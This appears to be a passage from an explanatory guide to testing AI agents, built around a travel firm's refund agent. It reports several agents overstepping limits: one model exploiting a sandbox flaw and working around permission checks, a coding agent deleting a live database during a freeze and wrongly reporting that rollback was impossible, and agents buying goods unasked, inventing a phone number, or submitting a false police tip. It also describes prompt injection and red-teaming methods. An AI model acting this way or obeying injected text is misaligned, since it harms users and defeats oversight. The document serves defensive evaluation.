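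Component tests are quick enough to run after every change, and when one fails, the firm knows where to look. But they can't find the date problem, and for this reason *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. A whole-task test would find the problem if a task happened to use an ambiguous date, but the firm would see only an unexpected refund with many possible explanations. The integration test narrows these down. Once the firm has found the fault, it can keep that test to check that the fault doesn't return, and use whole-task tests to look for failures nobody has thought of.

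### Changing one step and rerunning the agent

The firm can test a suspected cause by changing it. It replays the trial up to the look-up, replaces `09/08/2026` with `2026-08-09`, keeps everything else the same, and lets the agent continue. A single rerun is weak evidence, so the firm runs ten with each date. If the agent pays wrongly in seven reruns with the original date and in none with the new one, the estimated effect of the date format is 70 percentage points.

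Researchers also corrupt one step deliberately and measure how many more results go wrong. Gurram did this with seven models and simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. Each model attempted the same task twice, once normally and once with a corrupted first tool call. After the model wrote the call, the software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London, and the agent received the result of the altered call. The agent could not refuse the change, but it could notice that something was wrong and repeat the call. This design measures the effect of one particular error, unlike tests that inject random tool faults.

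The rule-based checker described earlier graded both runs in each pair against what the correct calls would have returned. Across 1,085 pairs, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the normal runs to 74.5% in the corrupted runs. In 286 pairs only the corrupted run was wrong, and in 47 only the normal run was wrong, so the net effect was 239 pairs, or 22.0 percentage points.

The effect was larger in the 376 pairs where the agent ran at least one tool in the corrupted run and made no malformed calls. In these pairs, the error rate rose by 44.7 points, and the agent failed two thirds of the tasks it had solved without the corruption. Gurram selected these pairs by what happened after the corruption, so the 44.7-point rise is descriptive and not a clean causal estimate. Agents rarely recovered, and in 157 of the 286 newly wrong results, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

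Gurram then graded the same pairs in other ways:

| Grader | Errors, normal run | Errors, corrupted run | Effect, all pairs | Effect, the 376 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 points | +44.7 points |
| Majority of three model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 points | +9.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini as the only judge | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 points | +13.6 points |
| Word matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 points | −9.6 points |

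The model judges and the word matcher relied on the reference texts, which don't contain the answers. The three judges together marked about two thirds of answers wrong in both conditions, so their results showed little difference between the two. The word matcher accepted answers that shared words with the reference, and an answer about the wrong city can share those words. A researcher who had only the three judges would have reported an effect that might be zero. Earlier versions of Gurram's paper relied on those judges and reported an effect of 3.4 points on a larger set of pairs.

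Corruption had almost no effect on one model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, but this is little evidence of robustness. The model ran no tool in 165 of its 175 corrupted runs and was wrong about 95% of the time in both conditions. It often invented tool results, which a rule-based count found in 38.5% of its logs. That figure is a lower bound because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged.

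Most of the fabrication came from the scaffold fault described earlier. In 462 of the 469 logs in which a commercial model had run no tool, the model had written a tool call and a final answer together. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, issued tool calls in 61% of logs with this scaffold and in 93.5% when it used its built-in function calling. A firm that blamed the model and replaced it could therefore still have had the fault. The simulated tools probably did not cause the fabrication, because in a pilot with 320 pairs of runs it was about as common with real tools (11.6%) as with simulated ones (13.8%).

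The 22-point figure may not hold elsewhere, because all the models in this study are old and Gurram changed only one argument of the first call, in one scaffold, with one run per condition. The disagreement between graders matters beyond this study, since no experiment of this kind can measure an effect that its grader doesn't detect.

### Labelling failed logs

Evaluators can rerun a trial only if they can restore its environment. When a firm has only the logs of past failures, people can read them and label what went wrong.

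Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent systems: ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. They read 150 logs closely and listed 14 kinds of failure. Human annotators who used the list agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.88, and a model annotator agreed with them at 0.77.

System design accounted for 44.2% of the labelled failures. This category includes ignoring the task's specification, repeating steps and losing the conversation history. Another 32.3% were coordination failures between agents. In one log, an agent in charge of a phone app had the rules for the username but didn't pass them on, the supervising agent didn't ask, and the login kept failing. The remaining 23.5% were failures to check the result, such as stopping too early or approving faulty work.

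The label "system design" names a cause but is based only on behaviour. An agent may repeat steps because the model is weak or because the scaffold doesn't specify when to stop. Cemri and colleagues therefore changed ChatDev's design while keeping the same model. Better role instructions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and a design that added a check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. These results are better evidence about causes than the share of failures in each category, although they come from one system.

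Some of these failures are also common in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to failed and successful runs. With Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%, so finding this fault in the log of a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure.

People agree much less about where a run went wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every faulty step in 289 logs, which took about 346 hours. Of the steps marked as faulty, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept one that started by writing code. The experts had no guidance on what counts as a correct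 approach, which probably lowered their agreement.

The agent may also not be at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed logs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. *Verifying the Verifiers* gave a model judge a sandbox where it could run code and tests to separate agents' errors from faulty tasks. The judge reached a kappa of about 0.83, compared with 0.929 between human annotators.

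### Letting a model find the fault

Reading logs takes so long that researchers want a model to do it. In *automatic failure attribution*, a model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the correct step as the earliest one whose error makes the system fail. *Step accuracy* is how often the model names that step. *Agent accuracy* is how often it names the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step.

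The usual test for tracing failures is Who&When, a set of 184 logs of failed runs that experts labelled. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) introduced CHIEF, a method that turns a log into a graph of causes before looking for the fault. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested general models on three newer sets of logs, all with injected errors. The ALFAgent logs come from a text-game agent and are part of a larger benchmark. AFTraj also includes natural failures, and in Aegis the model must identify every faulty agent in a conversation.

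| Logs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system (58 logs) | CHIEF | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems (126 logs) | CHIEF | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| ALFAgent, injected errors | GPT-4.1 | – | 58.8% |
| AFTraj, injected errors | GPT-4.1 | – | 48.1% |
| AFTraj, natural failures | GPT-4.1 | – | 54.5% |
| Aegis, injected errors | GPT-4.1 | 20.7% (exact set of agents) | – |

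The agent at fault is easier to identify than the step, because a system has only a few agents but may take dozens of steps. Long logs make the step harder to find. The collection by In and colleagues used the same two sources of agent systems, and its logs averaged 33 steps for the hand-built system and eight for the others. Newer methods are still less accurate at identifying the step than the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports better step accuracy on both halves of Who&When, but still finds it markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method.

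Researchers can build large benchmarks by injecting errors, because they know where they put each fault. *Who&When Pro*, the source of the ALFAgent logs, has 12,326 logs of failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* includes only injections that turned a success into a failure.

Injecting an error can also leave clues to where it is. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each ALFAgent step without comparing it with the others. It found the faulty step in all 311 logs, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in 56% to 59%. The written reasoning also stopped right after the error in all but one log. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The untrained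 judges lost at most nine. High scores on injected errors may therefore come from recognising signs of the injection. On AFTraj, a similar classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones.

Training on injected errors can still help with real failures. *AgenTracer* describes a small model that was trained on logs labelled through replay and fault injection and beat larger general models by up to 18.18% on Who&When.

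In and colleagues blame the low scores on benchmarks that accept only one answer. They asked each model three times and scored how well its ranking of suspect steps matched the experts' votes, where 1 is a perfect match. On logs from the hand-built system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. That is still far from agreement with the experts, so the benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. Combining models from different companies raised the score to about 0.50.

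At this level of accuracy, the travel firm should treat a named step as a possible cause and test it by correcting that step and rerunning the agent. Xu and Gao mention DoVer, a method that automates this.

### When several faults are necessary

The wrong refund of €192 depended on at least three conditions. The look-up tool returned an ambiguous date, the model guessed its meaning without requesting clarification, and the refund tool paid without checking the deadline itself. Changing any one condition would have prevented the payment. An experiment that changed them one at a time would therefore attribute the full €192 to each, for a total of €576, three times the actual loss.

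More reruns can't determine how much of the blame belongs to each part. The Shapley value, a common rule from game theory, would divide the loss equally here, at €64 each, but that is a convention for sharing blame. Another convention is to name the earliest wrong step, which here would be the model's misreading, because the tool's date was correct and a missing deadline check is not a step in the log. Some benchmarks avoid part of the problem by accepting more than one answer. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some logs in *Who&When Pro* have several acceptable attributions, and *POIROT* (2026) lets the answer be a set of faulty components.

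Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the model misreads the date and an outdated policy file also allows refunds for late cancellations. The agent still pays the refund if only one fault is corrected, so each appears harmless until both are corrected together. Testing every combination of ten suspected faults would take 1,024 versions of the agent, each run repeatedly.

The firm can choose a repair without deciding what to blame for the failure. Making the date format clearer takes little work but prevents only this misreading. A deadline check in the refund tool takes more work, but it would also stop late refunds caused by a misread policy or a bad handover.

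## Security tests: attacking the agent on purpose

The faults traced so far were all accidents, but the refund agent also reads text from strangers, some of whom may want to misuse it. A chat model that reads a hostile web page can write a bad answer, which usually does no harm until a person acts on it. An agent can act on what it reads without waiting for a person, using whatever tools and permissions it has.

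*Prompt injection* means hiding hostile instructions in material that an agent reads while working. Suppose hotels can attach notes to a booking, and one note tells any AI assistant to sign its emails "Captain Pineapple". Neither the customer nor the travel firm asked for this, so an agent that signs the confirmation email that way has obeyed text it should have treated as data. The signature is harmless, but a note could use the same weakness to redirect a refund.

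CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the problem to the scaffold, which combines the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into one input without clearly separating them. The attacker also doesn't have to pick a victim, since, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out, the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that follows its instructions. And unlike a customer who argues for an improper refund, the person who gave the agent its task may not know that anything is wrong.

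### What a hijacking test measures

A hijacking test gives the agent a legitimate task and places a hostile goal in the data it reads. AgentDojo, a framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, does this in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. For the refund agent, the legitimate task could be the €192 refund, and the hostile goal could be the silly signature. The tester runs the task with and without the note and calculates three scores. *Useful work* is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes without an attack. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked trials in which it carries out the hostile goal. *Useful work under attack* is the share of attacked trials in which it completes the legitimate task.

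These invented results show why a tester needs all three:

| Agent | Useful work | Attack success rate | Useful work under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops at any suspicious text | 90% | 1% | 4% |
| Does its job and obeys the note | 90% | 85% | 88% |
| Does its job and ignores the note | 90% | 1% | 88% |

If attack success is the only measure, an agent that does nothing is the safest. An agent that stops when it finds suspicious text in a booking note scores as well as one that ignores the text, but anyone who can attach notes to bookings could use such text to block refunds.

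### From 11% to 81%

CAISI's study, published in January 2025, used AgentDojo to test agents built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting such attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK's AISI on *red teaming*, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The team developed new attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tried them on tasks it had held back, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

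The model was the same in both tests, so the 70-point difference comes entirely from the attacks. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the system. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding more serious attack goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. The agent often carried these out too. The model is now two years old, so the 81% figure does not describe current agents.

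### A competition against 13 models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, pays members of the public to look for attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with AISI, CAISI and several AI companies, with $40,000 in prizes. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

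In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. Code checked the action and a model judge checked the message. Participants made 8,648 successful attacks, including at least one against every model. Attempts succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). Even at that low rate, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

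These rates exclude harmful actions that the agent's message revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. A travel firm would lose the money whether or not the agent concealed the action.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, while those that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who practises only on a weak model may therefore learn little about a strong one. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between capability and attack success was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such comparisons to people choosing a model for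 an agent.

Gray Swan has continued the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes an October round with $300,000 in prizes.

### Why a fixed set of attacks goes stale

Once an attack is known, developers can train their models to resist it, and attackers can change it. A fixed set of attacks then measures resistance to old ones. Anthropic's September 2026 results for Fable 5.1, which came from two tests, show how misleading this can be. One test used 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The other used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to write its own attacks, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each.

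| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Shade: successful attempts | Shade: scenarios broken | Shade: scenarios broken with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 resisted the fixed attacks better than Opus 5 but did worse against Shade. Extra safeguards use probes to inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, but Shade still broke nearly half of the scenarios with these probes in place.

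The two tests differ in more than the novelty of the attacks. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, and Shade had many more attempts. The fixed attacks also covered other kinds of work, although in coding alone they succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. They succeeded against most models from other companies 24% to 53% of the time. That comparison favours Anthropic somewhat less than it seems, because Claude ran with classifiers that passed some requests to an older model, and the other companies' models may have run with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test.

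Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it more secure. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained it on the successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 and the other 4,282. At worst, new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the model trained on the smaller one in 11. The sample is small, but the larger collection gave worse results in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute this to the tools rewording the same few tricks. A vendor's claim that its agent survived thousands of attacks therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how many different techniques were used.

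### One attempt or two hundred

An attacker can often try again at almost no cost and needs only one success. The relevant measure is therefore pass@k, here the chance that at least one of k attempts achieves the attacker's goal. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate across five hostile goals rose from 57% to 80%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* cites Gray Swan figures showing that very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred.

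If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The real figures are lower because some scenarios fail within a few attempts and others withstand many. A tester should therefore report how many scenarios the attacker broke at least once, as well as the share of attempts that succeeded.

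How well an agent resists attacks also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

If each hostile email sent to the travel firm has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in a thousand works is 63%. Anthropic argues that repeated attempts also make detection more likely, but this helps only if someone is looking for them.

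### What the attacker gains

An average over different hostile goals gives a silly signature the same weight as a stolen refund. Suppose notes change the refund agent's signature in 19% of trials and the card that receives the money in 1%. The average is 10%. Fixing only the signature problem would cut the average to 0.5%, but refunds would still go to the wrong card in 1% of trials.

CAISI's average of 57% covered goals ranging from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Attempts to get the agent to run a malicious script often succeeded, and they are serious because such a script can enable other attacks. Data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it because the damage would be much greater.

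Reporting success rates by type of attack requires enough cases of each type. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, reports success rates for data theft of 20% on one model and 10% on two others. Its rates for service disruption are 100%, 75% and 75%, but its smallest categories have only two to four cases each, so a different outcome in one case would change a category's rate by 25 to 50 percentage points.

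### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but when attacks fail, the testers may only have lacked the time or methods to find one. In each of nine coding scenarios out of 40, all 200 of Shade's attempts on Fable 5.1 failed. By the formula used earlier for trials without a failure, Shade's true success rate in any one of those scenarios could still be 1.5% per attempt, and a better attacker's could be higher.

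The number of successful attacks in the competition rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off, so a larger budget would have found more. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results. One participant wrote a family of near-identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but the company's chief executive told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical expertise than tricking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it.

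Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, but a more skilled group could have scored higher. As they note, the rates don't predict how often attacks will happen or succeed in real use.

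### Testing the permissions instead

If nobody can show that an agent will resist every attack, the firm can assume that one will succeed and limit the damage. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict what the agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. For example, a cap of €2,000 a day on refunds without human approval would limit the firm's daily loss from automatic refunds to €2,000, however often attacks succeed.

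Testers can test such limits without a clever attacker or a model. They replace the model with a short program that sends the tools the requests a hijacked agent might make, then check the responses and the database.

| Request | What the tools should do |
|---|---|
| Refund €192 to the card that paid for the booking | Pay |
| Refund €192 to a different card | Refuse |
| Refund €200.01 | Hold for approval |
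| Refund €150 twice on one €240 booking | Refuse the second request |
| Refund a booking that starts in three days | Refuse |
| Send an email to an address that isn't on the booking | Refuse |
| Open the booking of a customer who hasn't written in | Refuse |

If ordinary code enforces the limits and gives the same response every time, one trial per request is usually enough. The firm should also send several requests at the same time, in case two refunds can each pass the check before the database records either.

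A limit works only if the agent can't go around it. If the refund agent also has a command line with access to the database, it can bypass the checks in the refund tool. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, Anthropic's partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic's own monitoring found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks to finish a user's task. The firm using the refund agent therefore also needs to test the real agent with a permission blocking the obvious route, to see whether it stops or finds another.

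NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) also advises organisations to verify and strengthen containment before they restart an agent after an incident. CAISI, which helped write this guidance, launched an agent standards initiative in February 2026 that includes research on agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

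Permissions can't prevent harm that uses only permitted actions. A hijacked refund agent could cancel a €240 booking that the customer wanted to keep and refund the permitted €192 to her own card. She would lose €48 and her room, even though every tool worked as intended. The firm could require her to confirm each cancellation through a link, which would stop this attack but add a step for everyone. Requiring staff to approve every refund would be safer still, but the agent would save them little work. Townsend (2026), in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, describes security chiefs facing the same trade-off. To measure how much its limits reduce the agent's usefulness, the firm can rerun its ordinary refund tasks with the limits switched on and count how many the agent still completes without help.

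## Trials in real settings, monitoring after release and incident reports

All the tests described so far take place in an environment the tester controls. The travel firm's bookings are copies, its customers are invented, and a tool fails only when somebody makes it fail. Evidence from outside that environment comes from trials on real jobs, monitoring of the agent's daily work after release, and incident reports.

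### An agent publishes an iPhone app

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes *open-world evaluations* as trials in which an agent attempts one or a few tasks, usually in a real setting, that would each take a person days or weeks. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill under test, as long as they record when and why. The main result is a close reading of the logs rather than a score. In one example, Claude ran a small office shop, and customers persuaded it to give away stock. In another, Claude agents spent two weeks and about $20,000 writing a C compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from a standard compiler with its optimisations switched off.

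The same researchers started a project called CRUX to run such trials regularly. In the first one, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already test coding, so the team was more interested in the publishing process, which includes security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy at a public address, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had almost complete control of a virtual Mac, and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail.

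The team did two dry runs to find faults in the set-up, and stopped both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People stepped in five times. Four interventions were unavoidable, because the scaffold crashed once and some steps, such as approving the release, required a person. The agent caused the fifth by failing to find login details it had received earlier. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgement call. Either way, a firm using such an agent would need somebody available to restart it.

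The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to development and submission. Nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. The team had set the scaffold to check every five minutes instead of the default 30. Partway through, the agent handed these checks to subagents and shortened its memory files without prompting, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Setting up the trial had taken eight hours of work and another $50.

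The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number when Apple's form required one, which the team had not noticed during the run. The agent had asked for help with the login details, but the team had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its screenshot in the store has visible formatting errors. A grader that checked only whether Apple had published the app would have missed these problems.

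### What one run can establish

One success proves that an agent can publish an app with very little help. This is useful to Apple even without a success rate, because a spammer whose agent succeeds one time in ten can submit ten times as many apps. Kapoor and colleagues therefore told Apple's security team four weeks before publishing the result.

The run does not show how often the agent would succeed. An agent with a true success rate of 5% succeeds in one trial out of 20 on average, so a single success rules out only rates below 5% at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is above 90%, the team would need 29 successes in a row. If each run cost as much as the first, these trials would cost $29,000 and add 29 trivial apps to Apple's queue.

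Selective reporting can make a single success even weaker evidence. If 20 teams each try a task that agents complete 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and people will hear only about the success. Readers therefore need to know how many full attempts came before the published one.

One run also follows only one course of events. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the trial did not show how the agent would handle a rejection. A few runs are not enough to rank two models, because luck may affect the results more than the difference between the models does. Repeating the trial a year later would not be a fair comparison, since the web will contain more help by then, including descriptions of the first trial.

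Critics can reasonably call this unscientific. Kapoor and colleagues accept the limits, but reply that benchmarks differ from real work partly because their tasks are standardised. This reply is convincing for questions about whether something is possible or which kinds of failure occur. For example, one invented phone number is enough reason to add a check for invented data. But the reply doesn't help the travel firm, which wants to know how many refunds its agent will get wrong.

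### Introducing the refund agent in stages

The firm handles about 2,000 refunds a year, or nearly 40 a week, and these real requests are better test cases than any it could write. It can use them without giving the agent all the work at once.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the firm checks |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Read real requests. Its payment and email tools record what it tries to do but do nothing | Whether its refund matches the one staff paid |
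| Approval | Propose refunds, which staff release one by one | How often staff correct a proposal |
| Low limit | Pay up to €50 alone | Errors in a sample, complaints |
| Normal limit | Pay up to €200 alone | The same |

*Shadow running* puts no customer's money at risk. In four weeks, the agent would process about 150 requests. If it got all of them right, its error rate on similar requests could still be as high as 2%, by the formula used earlier for trials without a failure. When the agent's decision differs from the staff's, someone has to check which is correct, because staff make mistakes too.

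The method tests conversations poorly. Customers receive the staff's emails, not the agent's, so their replies answer questions the agent never asked. The firm learns whether the agent calculates refunds correctly, but not whether its messages would confuse people or whether it would give in to an angry customer.

The approval stage fills part of that gap because customers now receive the agent's messages, once staff have approved them. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and requiring approval for irreversible actions until the controls have worked in real use. But staff who have approved a hundred correct refunds may stop reading them carefully. The firm can measure this by occasionally inserting wrong proposals and counting how many the staff catch. It should also decide in advance what result would justify the next stage, because otherwise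 it may move on after a single week without incidents.

To find out whether the agent does better than the staff, the firm can run a *randomised comparison*, in which chance decides who handles each request. If staff decided, they would probably keep the difficult cases, making the agent look better than it is. Comparing rare errors takes many requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong refunds from 2% to 4%, the firm would need about 1,140 requests in each group, and the two groups together would take more than a year to fill. Common outcomes need fewer requests. If 20% of customers write back with a question after dealing with staff and 30% after dealing with the agent, about 290 requests in each group would be enough, which the firm would have in 15 weeks.

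### Watching the agent at work

Once the agent pays refunds on its own, staff will only see its mistakes if they check. Suppose a member of staff reviews ten randomly chosen refunds a week. If a fault suddenly makes 20% of refunds wrong, the first week's sample has an 89% chance of containing at least one of them. If only 2% are wrong, the chance is 18%. Reviewing a small sample therefore reveals a serious breakdown quickly but can take weeks to reveal a slight decline.

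The firm should also review refunds that look suspicious, such as those that took many steps or led to a complaint. It has to count these separately, because adding them to the random sample would make the error rate look higher than it is.

Some problems are too urgent for a weekly review. Code can raise an alert at once if the agent pays twice on one booking, skips the identity check or starts getting many more tool errors than usual. Pan and colleagues recommend checking every action before it takes effect, with software that the agent can't switch off. The response should depend on the danger, and can range from keeping more detailed logs to pausing the agent, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the whole system. To judge whether this works, they suggest measuring how many serious actions the checks miss, how many false alarms they cause, how long it takes to detect and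 contain a problem, and what share of unsafe actions the checks stop in time.

An alert is of little use if the firm can't roll back. *Rollback* can mean returning to the previous version of the agent, which is easy if the firm has saved the old instructions and scaffold and can still rent the old model. It can also mean undoing what the agent did, which is harder. The firm can restore a cancelled booking only if the hotel still has the room, and it can't unsend an email. The firm should practise both kinds of rollback before it raises the agent's limit.

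### Why a test result expires

The travel firm's agent can change even if the firm does not alter it. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports that companies hosting models had replaced a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while keeping the same web address. Two trials that list the same model name may therefore have tested different models.

The tools and websites around the agent also change. A booking partner may rename a field or redesign a page, much as changes to real websites broke some of OSWorld's tasks. Customers' behavior changes too. After an airline strike, many more of them will ask for things the policy doesn't cover. Some may also learn which phrases get the agent to give them more.

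An agent that keeps notes between cases changes itself, so a test that begins with an empty memory is weak evidence about an agent with six months of notes, some of them wrong. For systems that update themselves, Pan and colleagues recommend treating every lasting change as a repair, with a version number, independent tests and a comparison of failure rates before and after.

The firm can slow this process by renting a dated version of the model, if the developer offers one, and by recording the version of every part in each log. It can also run the same 20 refund tasks every night. Suppose the agent normally passes 95% of them, its failures are independent, and the firm sets an alarm for four or more failures in one night. There would be about six false alarms a year. If the success rate fell to 80%, the alarm would have an 83% chance of going off within two nights. A fall to 90% would take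 about a week to detect, on average. The nightly tasks can't detect changes in customers' requests because the tasks stay the same. The firm needs its weekly sample for that, and it should turn new kinds of request into new tasks.

### Two incidents from 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had ordered a freeze on all changes. By his account on X, the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then sent him a message saying a rollback was impossible. He tried one, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

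The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and the agent's permissions still let it delete live data. Testing whether the model obeyed the freeze might have missed this, because an agent can obey a freeze in a hundred trials and break it in the next. A permission test like the one described for the refund tools would have found the problem with a single delete request, without running the model.

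The other incident involved Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked it to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen through a delivery service for $31.43, including fees, without asking him first. Operator should have asked for confirmation before any purchase.

OpenAI's tests had found this kind of failure. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. At that rate, if a thousand users each gave it one such task, about 80 would not be asked to confirm. OpenAI released the product with other safeguards, but they didn't stop this purchase. Deployers who see a safety score like this should ask what happens in the remaining cases.

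### Tests that reached real systems

Some incidents happen during the tests themselves. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes Claude's actions on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and reached data that should have required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

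In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police page, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Nobody had attacked the agent or asked it to deceive anyone, but an agent told to carry out tasks on random live pages will eventually fill in a form that somebody reads.

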